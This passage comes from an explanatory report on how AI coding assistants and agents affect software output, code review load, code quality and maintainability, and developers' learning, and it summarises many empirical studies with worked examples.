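All three coding gains from agents were statistically significant, but among the gains from assistants, only the rise in commits was. A Jira issue counts as resolved once engineers have deployed its code, and an *epic* is a project or feature made up of many issues. The estimated effects on both issues and epics were slightly positive. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, so finished work grew much more slowly than code.

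These coding gains are lower than in most other studies, probably because the researchers counted a whole firm as an adopter once it had the tool. If half of a firm's engineers use an agent and open 46% more pull requests while the other half work as before, the firm's total rises by only 23%.

Three months later, on 14 November, Chen and Stratton released a revision with somewhat different results, which the software writer Chris Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The revision covers 655 firms up to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton call the last result borderline. Assistants still made almost no difference to resolved issues.

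The new estimate for agents is above the 12% ceiling from August, so the earlier finding of no measurable increase is out of date. Firms with agents probably finish more work, but resolved issues grew less than half as fast as pull requests. The new estimate could be higher because the revision adds five months of data, when better agents were available, or because it covers a different set of firms.

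### Whether the issues had grown

Like pull requests, issues can change in size. Suppose a team used to file a separate issue for each of five reports that customers can download, and now builds all five under one issue with an agent's help. The team delivers the same work, but its issue count falls from five to one.

Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average prediction did not change after firms adopted AI, which is good evidence that engineers were not taking on visibly bigger issues. The method is less useful for detecting extra work that nobody asked for, such as more thorough tests, because an issue can look the same whether or not the engineer adds them.

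### More changes sent back

Much of the extra code was delayed in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI, reports the review figures from the August version. After firms adopted agents, the average review took 49% longer and reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

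The next table applies those averages to a firm that used to open 100 pull requests in a given period. The last row assumes that each pull request that is sent back needs one more review.

| | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 100 | 123 | +23% |
| Passed at the first review | 87 | 92 | +6% |
| Sent back for changes | 13 | 31 | +137% |
| Reviews needed | 113 | 154 | +36% |

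The firm opens 23 more pull requests, but 18 of them need repair. Reviewers' work grows by about a third, and the share of workers who do any reviewing rises by 14%.

Reviewers could be sending more changes back because the drafts are worse or because the reviewers have become stricter. The size of pull requests did not change significantly, so it can't explain much of the increase. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts are less finished than people's, and in Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change the quality of drafts as well as their number.

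METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) supports the idea that drafts are worse. SWE-bench uses automatic tests to score AI models' fixes for real programming issues, and maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written reference fixes, which METR allowed for in its comparison. METR does not regard the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting would probably help.

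There is also evidence of stricter reviewing. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their firm now required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code, after such code had caused outages. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. The rule also doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because the firm tightened its standards in response to faulty code.

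In the November figures, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the active review took 58.5% longer. If agents had only added more pull requests of the same kind, the wait would have grown, but each review should have taken about as long as before.

Firms cannot easily add reviewers, because reviewers must know the code. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. The junior engineer described a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week.

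AI reviewers had not filled the gap either. Nearly 80% of the firms had used one by March 2026, but the tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of all review comments. By contrast, at the one company He and colleagues studied, an AI reviewer checked most changes and people left about a third unread. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it without much reading, but he withdrew the claim after seeing that the typical firm in this larger sample reviewed more slowly and left more comments.

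### How slower review cancels faster writing

A large gain in coding can add little to delivery because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a change takes 100 hours, with 30 for writing, 20 for review and 50 for settling requirements, testing, deployment and everything else. These shares are invented for illustration. If review time rose by 49%, the increase in the August version, review would take about 10 more hours and cancel out the first 10 hours saved on writing.

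| Hours per change | Before | Writing twice as fast | Writing twice as fast, review 49% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 29.8 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 94.8 |
| Gain in delivery speed | | 18% | 5% |

Doubling the speed of writing code makes delivery 18% faster, because 100 hours of work now takes 85. Slower review adds back nearly 10 of the 15 hours saved, which reduces the gain to about 5%. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, delivery would be only 43% faster with review unchanged, and 25% faster with the longer review.

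The result depends heavily on how much of the work is writing code. DX (2026) cites Microsoft research in which engineers spent about 14% of their time writing code. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that writing and testing code take 25% to 35% of the development cycle. The next table repeats the calculation with those shares, keeping review at 20%.

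| Share of time spent writing | Writing twice as fast | Writing twice as fast, review 49% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 8% faster | 3% slower |
| 25% | 14% faster | 3% faster |
| 35% | 21% faster | 8% faster |

With these numbers, a firm breaks even when writing code takes about 20% of delivery time. Below that share, writing code twice as fast saves less time than the longer reviews add.

The arithmetic covers the time one change takes, which doesn't determine a firm's total output. An engineer whose pull request is waiting for review usually starts on something else, so a longer wait delays that change without necessarily reducing how many she finishes. Review reduces total output when the queue keeps growing, or when reviewing takes up hours that people would have spent on other work.

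The second of these seems to have happened. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. With those changes, a team that had spent 30 hours on coding and 20 on review would spend about 23 on coding and 29 on review. The total would rise from 50 hours to about 52, so the extra review would take up all the time saved on coding.

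Data from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code changes, show a similar gap. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that CircleCI analysed 28 million automated runs and found 59% more activity overall. For the median team, however, activity on the main branch, where teams put finished changes, fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. The 59% may be an average raised by a few very busy teams, in which case the typical team's gap is smaller than the 59% and 7% figures suggest.

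### From commits to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied individual developers instead of firms. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. To see how much of this reported speedup reached users, the researchers combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool between 2022 and 2026.

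They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. By 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI tools privately, so comparing adopters with people in the same week would have hidden part of the effect. However, anything else that changed during the year can affect the result. Adopters were not pulling ahead of their matches before they adopted, which is reassuring, but a big new project could still explain both the adoption and the extra code, as in Quispe and Xu's study.

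The next table gives the combined effect of completion tools, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with a 30% increase in releases. Completion tools alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. Pipeline Mag reports later figures from the same researchers, covering more than 500,000 developers, in which commits rose by 240% and projects by 80%, but releases again rose by 30%.

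The gains in code are many times larger than at the Jellyfish firms. Chen and Stratton's averages include engineers who barely used the tools. Many public projects on GitHub have one author and no reviewer, so a developer can add thousands of lines without anyone asking her to change them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The key parameter is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value of zero means the two are needed in fixed proportions, and a very high value means they are nearly interchangeable. The researchers estimate 0.25, which is fairly close to fixed proportions.

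For one stage, with equal weight on the two inputs, the model looks like this:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort, both relative to their old levels. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are invented to keep the example simple. If human effort stays the same (H = 1) and twice as much code arrives (A = 2), output rises by 21%. If ten times as much code arrives, output rises by 26%, and more code beyond that adds almost nothing. After a second stage of the same kind, the 26% gain shrinks to 10%.

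This shows how a seventeenfold increase in code can lead to only a modest increase in releases. It also means the next improvement in code-writing matters less than the last, unless AI takes over some of the human work in the later stages. Demirer and colleagues find signs that agents, unlike completion tools, already do some of this work.

The researchers also counted new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for free software, and measured use by counting ratings or downloads during an application's first three months. Since mid-2025 the number of new applications has risen sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, more mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use did not increase in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new applications did not attract even a modest audience.

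Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra applications are poor or people need more time to discover them. Their data also leave out software that companies sell to other businesses or build for their own use. A bank that automates a back-office process gains from it even though nobody downloads the software, so the lack of downloads is weak evidence about the value of AI inside firms. Chen and Stratton's data on resolved issues are better suited to assessing that value.

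### No detectable change in employment

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in firms' total or engineering employment that they could attribute to AI. They measured total employment by counting people who named each firm as their employer on LinkedIn, and engineering employment by counting active workers in the Jellyfish data. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and of more than 13.8% in engineering employment.

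Chen and Stratton's results are evidence against mass layoffs caused by agents at the average firm up to March 2026, but a cut of one engineer in ten could have gone undetected. For example, if a firm with 1,000 employees, 100 of them engineers, cut 13 engineering jobs because of agents, it would lose 13% of its engineers and 1.3% of its staff. Both losses are within the range that Chen and Stratton could not exclude.

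*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that national developer employment was at a record level in March 2026, after three years of AI use. This doesn't show how many developers firms would have employed without AI.

Chen and Stratton's estimates also depend on their assumption that the timing of adoption was nearly accidental. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) argues that observational studies cannot reliably separate a firm's choice to adopt AI from other shocks that hit it at the same time. For example, a growing firm might buy agents and recruit engineers as part of one plan, which would hide any jobs the agents replaced. The study instead compares firms whose contract reviews with GitHub came earlier with firms whose reviews came later. GitHub had set those schedules before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated to a firm's hiring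 plans.

The same study describes three ways in which AI can change a firm's demand for engineers. The firm may build more software, move tasks between roles and levels of seniority, or need less labour for the work it already does. The first raises employment and the third lowers it, so total employment can stay the same even when both effects are large.

### Reasons the gap may close or be smaller than it looks

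When an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper appeared, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, Jellyfish published its own list of possible explanations. Jellyfish sells measurement software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but several of its points are reasonable.

One possible explanation is that output lags behind adoption because firms need time to turn faster coding into finished projects. A lag would explain the rise in resolved issues between the August and November versions, but so would better agents. The gain in code also grew between the versions, so finished work has not caught up. A lag should also be shorter for single issues than for whole epics, yet in August neither had risen significantly.

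Jellyfish also suggests that firms use AI mainly on low-risk work, such as backlogs of minor bugs, and that engineers spend the time they save on extra testing or tidying old code. Both would make the number of resolved issues a poor measure of what the firm gained. Tidying old code is valuable, but the benefit might not appear until a year later, when the next feature takes less time to build. But judging by the November estimates, much of the time saved on coding went into reviewing, and time spent repairing weak drafts should be subtracted from the time the agent saves.

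A stronger reply is that firms may reorganise review. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years in their November version. If review continues to improve at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 (roughly 10% a year) and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4% (roughly 35% a year). Five-year simulations are fragile, but these two differ only in the speed of review, so they show how much of the possible gain depends on it.

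Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can take over a process as long as it doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Review depends on both, which is why most reviewers already know the code they check. Firms can make review easier by asking for smaller changes and better tests. They can also shorten it by approving more changes without reading them, and Woodruff points out that a manager's dashboard would look the same in both cases. A future study that finds faster reviews and more resolved issues will therefore need to measure separately whether the software works.

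The reply about quality is the hardest of these to assess. An early analysis by Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI contained 18% more code. If the extra lines are tests and documentation, firms have gained something that issue counts leave out. In the November version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly negative. Since each firm was writing 44% more code, that implies fewer reported bugs per line, though writing longer code for the same job would also lower that rate.

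Firms kept faults out, but the code had first passed a slower and more demanding review, so the bug figures can't show that agents write sound code. Woodruff adds that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Chen and Stratton also had no data on outages.

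## Code quality in open-source projects that adopted AI tools

Reverts stayed flat at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, but reverts are a poor measure of maintainability. Open-source projects publish every version of their code, so researchers can score the code itself. Several groups have done this for projects that adopted AI tools, mostly with a program called SonarQube.

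### Warnings and complexity

A *static-analysis warning* is a message from a program that reads code without running it and checks it against a list of rules. The line below should accept an order only if its price and quantity are both positive:

```
if price > 0 and price > 0:
```

SonarQube warns when the same expression appears on both sides of "and". Here the warning points to a real bug, because the programmer forgot the quantity. Other rules concern tidiness, such as unused variables or names that break the language's conventions. A simple count of warnings gives a bug and an untidy name the same weight, and it includes some false alarms.

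SonarQube also misses faults that break none of its rules. If a shop requires at least ten items per order, a line that only checks for a positive quantity is wrong, but SonarQube can't detect the error because it doesn't have the shop's requirement.

*Cognitive complexity* estimates how hard code is to follow. Each branch or loop adds one point, plus another point for every branch or loop that it sits inside. Here are two versions of a rule that gives free delivery to members who spend more than 50 and live in the country:

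```
if member:                     +1
    if total > 50:             +2
        if domestic:           +3
            ship_free()

if not member: return          +1
if total <= 50: return         +1
if not domestic: return        +1
ship_free()
```

Both versions do the same thing, but the first scores 6 and the second 3, because a reader of the first has to keep the outer conditions in mind. The score ignores names and design, so renaming "member" to "x2" would make the code harder to read without changing its score.

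Researchers usually add up the warnings and complexity scores for the whole codebase. Both totals tend to rise as a project grows, even if the new code is no worse than the old.

### A short burst of speed after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Developers can add a file to a project that tells Cursor how to behave, so the researchers searched GitHub for these files and used the date of the first one as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project was about 17 months old and had three contributors.

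To build a comparison group, the researchers estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and past activity. They matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language but never adopted Cursor. The comparison group contained 1,380 projects, some of which were matched with more than one adopter.

The match was imperfect. Adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests at adoption, compared with 266 in the comparison group. But the two groups had followed similar paths in the months before adoption, which supports the parallel trends assumption.

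In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison predicted and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that there was no significant gain in either measure. Averaged over the whole period, lines added rose by 28.6% and commits by 2.6%, though the rise in commits could be due to chance.

The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings rose by 30.3% on average and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. The share of duplicated code did not clearly change.

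The researchers also sorted a sample of warnings by type. The next table shows the average number of new warnings per project per month for some types.

| Type of warning | Before Cursor | After Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 |
| Leftovers, such as unused variables | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Overly complex code | 7.6 | 22.9 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Security problems | 1.8 | 3.8 |
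| Outdated functions | 17.8 | 13.4 |

Most of the increase in warnings was about style and tidiness. Warnings about likely bugs rose less, and warnings about outdated functions fell, perhaps because the models had learned from recent code. This sample has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of each change Cursor caused.

The main results also depend on the statistical method. He et al. repeated the calculation with two other forms of difference-in-differences. An older standard form, which can mislead when projects adopt at different times, gave increases of 18% in warnings and 26% in complexity. A newer form, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, gave decreases of 10% and 4%, neither statistically significant.

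The researchers suggest that the newer form is noisy because few projects adopted in any one month. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the newer form's 95% intervals reach only about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, well below the main results. All three methods found that Cursor adopters added more lines of code, so the evidence for increased output is stronger than the evidence for a decline in quality.

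### How much of the rise is just more code

A rise in warnings partly reflects a larger codebase. In a second analysis, He and colleagues predicted each month's warnings from the previous month's warnings, lines of code and whether the project had adopted Cursor. Size was the main factor, and a project with twice as much code had about 80% more warnings, whether or not it used Cursor. Among projects of the same size, Cursor adopters had no more warnings than the others, but their code was still about 9% more complex.

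This suggests that Cursor mostly added warnings by adding code, but the evidence is mixed. The analysis that found the 30% increase also adjusted for lines of code, so the two analyses give different estimates of how much of the increase remains after accounting for size. One reason may be that the second analysis controls for the previous month's warnings, so it can detect warnings that Cursor adds in a given month but treats those it added earlier as part of the starting point.

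In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compare the 30% rise in warnings with the 28.6% rise in lines added and conclude that warnings grew slightly faster than the code. But the 28.6% is the increase in lines added per month, not in the size of the codebase. A project that starts with 20,000 lines and adds 1,000 a month has 26,000 lines after six months. If it instead added 1,286 a month, which is 28.6% more, it would have about 27,700 lines, only about 7% more.

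Their own study measured code size directly, comparing 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 similar projects that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after. It also counted structural flaws, such as two parts of a program that depend on each other, so a developer cannot safely change one without checking the other. Adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison group, while the number of flaws stayed about the same (+1.1%, with an interval from −8% to +11%).

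Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the projects had more code and about as many flaws as before, so the drop doesn't show that agents improved the design. The rate is useful for judging whether new code is worse than old code, but the total number of flaws shows how much the maintainers have to look after.

The Java result is compatible with the Cursor result because the flaws in the Java study concern how the parts of a program fit together, whereas cognitive complexity concerns the code inside each function. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that AI may write more complex functions without breaking the boundaries between parts, though they did not test this.

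### How worse code could slow later work

He and colleagues argue that the lasting rise in complexity helps explain why the burst of speed ended. Developers have to understand a function before changing it, and that takes longer when the code is tangled. More warnings also mean more possible problems to check.

The researchers tested this by asking whether projects with more complex code added fewer lines in the following month. A busy month can itself make code more complex, so they used complexity from two and three months earlier to help separate cause from effect. Their results imply that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 39%, and that doubling its warnings cuts them by about a third. (The paper gives losses of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these are the gains that the same results imply from halving complexity or warnings.)

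The effect of complexity and warnings on lines added is too small to explain the whole slowdown. The model estimates that a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%, while Cursor alone raises them to 2.8 times their usual level. To cancel that gain, complexity would have to more than quadruple, or warnings would have to grow to nearly six times their original level.

He et al. therefore think that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated when it did poorly on harder work, and used it less. Projects had higher output in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, which fits this explanation. But developers might also edit those files because they are busy, and a project may add less code because its developers have finished what they wanted to build.

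### Agents in projects that already used AI editors

Most of the Cursor adopters in that study started before coding agents were common. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used a similar method to study agents that submit their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests and dated adoption by the first one.

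They separated 401 projects that showed no trace of AI editing tools from 117 that had used such tools before adopting an agent. To detect these tools, they looked for settings files for Cursor, Copilot or Windsurf in each project. They compared each group with projects that had the same history of editing tools.

| Change after adopting an agent | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editing tools came first |
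|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

Projects new to AI sped up a lot and were still adding considerably more code six months later, while those that already used AI editing tools sped up only briefly. But warnings rose by about 18% in both groups, and code complexity rose by about 39% on average.

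Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with earlier AI tools had already received most of the benefit of AI. Those projects were also larger and busier, with a median of 423 stars and 740 pull requests, compared with 68 and 122 for projects without earlier tools. Larger, busier projects may review changes more carefully, which would limit the gain from an agent whatever tools they had used before. Some projects in the group without earlier tools had probably used AI too, since a developer can use a completion tool or a chatbot without leaving a file behind.

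Code growth is unlikely to explain the 43% rise in complexity in the second group, because those projects did not add more lines than expected. This is some of the better evidence that agents write more complex code. However, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent may not have caused all of the rise.

These estimates show the same pattern with newer tools and in other projects. They don't resolve the disagreement between methods, because they use the same statistical method as the main Cursor results.

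### Written instructions for the agent

The average increase in complexity may hide differences between teams. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which of the same projects kept written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. A typical file might include a rule against "magic numbers", which are unexplained values such as 86400 used in place of a named constant for the seconds in a day. Other files describe the project's design or set up an agent for a particular job, such as checking security.

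Of the 509 traceable projects, 273 had such files by November 2025 and 236 did not. The next table covers only projects where an agent was the first AI tool.

| Change after adopting an agent | No written instructions | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated code | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

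Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in those without, and warnings rose a little over half as much. Both groups sped up. Instructions take little effort to write, so adding them would be an attractive remedy if they caused the difference.

The timing makes that doubtful. Only 3.8% of the projects in the table with instructions had committed them before the month they adopted an agent. Nearly all the others added them when they adopted the agent or later, so the instructions could not have shaped all the code the agent wrote during the study. Teams that write instructions may also review more strictly or use better models. Across the whole sample, projects with instructions were more popular, and their median number of pull requests was more than four times that of projects without them.

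Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their results as a hypothesis for later studies to test. They note that some teams may have written instructions because the agent was already causing problems. If so, the comparison would understate the benefit of the instructions.

The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. Each rise in complexity is statistically significant by itself, but both estimates are imprecise. A rough test that treats the groups as independent gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference.

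The Cursor study also shows that written instructions don't guarantee simple code. It identified adopters by their Cursor instruction files, so every adopter had written instructions of some kind, yet complexity rose by an estimated 42%. However, those projects used older models, and a file's existence is little evidence of its quality.

### More tests and laxer reviews

Awan (2026) examined whether developers become less careful after their projects adopt AI agents. Warnings and complexity scores don't show this. The study, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, was presented at the software engineering conference ESEM. It followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after adoption, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity.

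After adoption, pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing also improved, though by less, and coding effort stayed stable. Awan found no sign that developers were leaving the work to the agent. The longer descriptions are weak evidence that developers took more care, because agents can write descriptions too.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same happened in the projects without agents. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Those trends could include AI, since developers in the comparison projects may have used AI tools privately.

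*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) suggests that agents do affect reviewing. It covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As these reviewers gained experience with agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period in the same projects, so a general drift towards leniency does not explain the increase. The pull requests had not become smaller either.

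Both findings can be true, because Awan compared projects with and without agents, while the other study compared agents' and people's changes within projects. Reviewers may be growing careless about agents' work, or they may have learned which of it they can trust. Approval rates cannot show which explanation is right without evidence on how many faults reviewers missed.

The finding on testing has some independent support. In *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), pull requests made with an agent's help changed tests more often than human-written ones in the same project. They mostly added new tests and less often altered or removed old ones. The researchers detected no difference in test coverage, the share of the changed code that the tests run. Tests also need upkeep, so adding more is an improvement only if they catch faults.

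Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, found little change in code quality after adoption. They used saved conversations with AI tools to date when 608 open-source projects adopted them. The share of commits that touched tests went from 5.2% to 6.0%, and the share of automatic checks that failed went from 29.1% to 27.4%. Bug fixes rose from 9.6% to 16.9% of commits, but mainly because total commits fell.

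The study is weak evidence that code quality held up, because it had no comparison group and most of the projects were very small. The projects averaged 1.4 active contributors before adoption, and in the median project no commits touched tests before or after adoption.

A project's code can become more complex even as its testing increases. An agent can write a tangled function along with a test that passes. The test will fail if a later change breaks the function, but it won't make the function easier to understand. It's also uncertain whether complexity scores predict how hard AI-written code is to work with, since they were designed with human-written code in mind. Experiments in which people later change AI-written code test that difficulty directly.

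## Whether AI-written code is harder to maintain

Markus Borg and colleagues, in *Echoes of AI*, asked developers to extend code that strangers had written, some of it with AI.

### Extending a stranger's code

The study's 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers, worked on RecipeFinder, a small Java web application, between October 2024 and January 2025. First, 76 of them changed its search function to take time into account, 39 with AI tools and 37 without. The other 75 then each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search to handle cost, without using AI or knowing who had written the code.

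In the first group, the median AI user finished in 30.7% less time. That comparison was not random, because the researchers gave AI to people who already liked working with it, so that fewer would break the rules. The random assignment in the second group makes its results better evidence:

| Result for the developers who extended the code | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
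|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Own rating of their productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the time difference runs from 90 minutes less on AI-written code to 38 minutes more, an increase of over a fifth. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in this group but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a penalty of that size.

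Only a third of the people assigned to extend a solution submitted a valid one, so the results leave out anyone who gave up because the code was tangled. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates.

The one warning sign in the code was that people who extended AI-written solutions added complexity to an already complicated function in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people who extended other solutions. Typically, they added a branch for cost to a search function that already had several. This fits the rise in complexity in open-source projects that adopted AI tools, although here it did not measurably slow anyone down.

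The quality score comes from CodeScene, Borg's employer. After the extension, the score was slightly higher, by 0.10, for code that a habitual AI user had first written with AI. It was 0.16 higher when the original author was an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner, so the author's skill mattered at least as much as the tool.

RecipeFinder started with about 2,500 lines of code, while the projects in METR's first trial averaged 1.1 million. A developer can read most of a small application in an afternoon, so it is unlikely to have many of the problems that arise when many parts depend on one another. Testing one extension also can't show how hard the code would be to maintain after fifty.

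The AI users had tools from late 2024, mostly Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent. Four of them still added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. Nobody without AI added more than 660. The median AI solution was shorter than the median hand-written one (123 lines against 166), so the risk of bloated code came from a few people. Agents make it much easier to add thousands of lines.

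### Core developers after Copilot's first release

The field evidence on maintenance is less favourable to AI. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied the limited preview of Copilot that GitHub launched in June 2021. They compared 1,660 of Microsoft's open-source projects in the five languages the preview officially supported, including Python and JavaScript, with 1,095 in other languages, such as Java and C++, from a year before the launch to a year after.

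Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more code and received 4.3% more pull requests. Contributors also had to rework their pull requests more, adding 2.4% more commits after first submitting them, adjusted for the number of pull requests.

Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign of *technical debt*, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. But contributors made the extra commits to repair code before merging it, so the commits may have kept poor code out of the project. The increase is small, and it is stronger evidence that AI-assisted drafts needed more work than it is that the finished code was harder to maintain.

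The larger change was in how contributors divided the work. The researchers ranked 1,699 contributors by their commits before the launch, so experience here means past activity in the projects. After the launch, the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits, while the most active quarter, the core contributors, made 19% fewer and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reviewing other people's code left experts less time for their own work, but their figures only partly support this. They estimate that a core contributor at Microsoft reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, out of 976. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as long as 164 commits. The contributor also opened only nine fewer pull requests, out of 160, so some of the drop in commits may come from putting the same work into fewer commits.

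Some of the pattern could also arise without Copilot. People who were unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, and unusually inactive people tend to become more active. To account for this shift, researchers have to compare core contributors with equally active people in the other languages. Xu and colleagues estimated Copilot's effect separately for each activity group, but their main model has no separate trend for core contributors.

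They also could not see who used Copilot. The preview went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub staff and to volunteers who maintained popular projects, so many of the less active contributors may not have had it. A conference version of the study has a more cautious title, *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers*, which suits the evidence better. The study does show how a project's total output can rise while its most active contributors write less.

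### How soon developers rewrite agents' code

If agents' code were poor, developers would probably have to rewrite it soon after merging. GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, raised this worry when it reported that more AI-assisted code was being changed within two weeks. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues, tracked 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, and compared agents' lines with people's lines in the same projects.

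The agents' lines lasted somewhat longer than people's. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning that at any given time, an agent's line that had survived so far was about 17% less likely to change than a person's. Developers changed agents' lines for reasons similar to those for changing human ones.

This result counts every pull request equally, so it can differ widely from a count by lines. Suppose an agent submits ten pull requests. One adds 9,000 lines that the team deletes a week later, and the other nine add 100 lines each that last for years. The deleted code is 10% of the agent's work by number of pull requests but 91% by lines.

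Results also varied by agent and by date. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code over the whole period, but longer among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. Other research cited by He and colleagues found that agents' code changed more after merging than people's. The evidence is therefore against the claim that agents' code is generally disposable, but it doesn't establish that their code lasts longer than human code.

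Survival is also an imperfect sign of quality. A line can last because it is correct or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. A file's size and recent activity were better predictors of whether an agent's line would change than the code was, so survival depends heavily on where a line is.

### Learning a new library with AI

Developers need to understand code to fix it, and AI can affect that understanding even when the code is good. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. The others could search the web and read the same instructions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

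The AI group scored 17% lower, which the researchers describe as two grade points. Anthropic, where they did the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, but the paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code.

AI users finished in about 23 minutes on average and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 35-minute time limit may have hidden part of the gain, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

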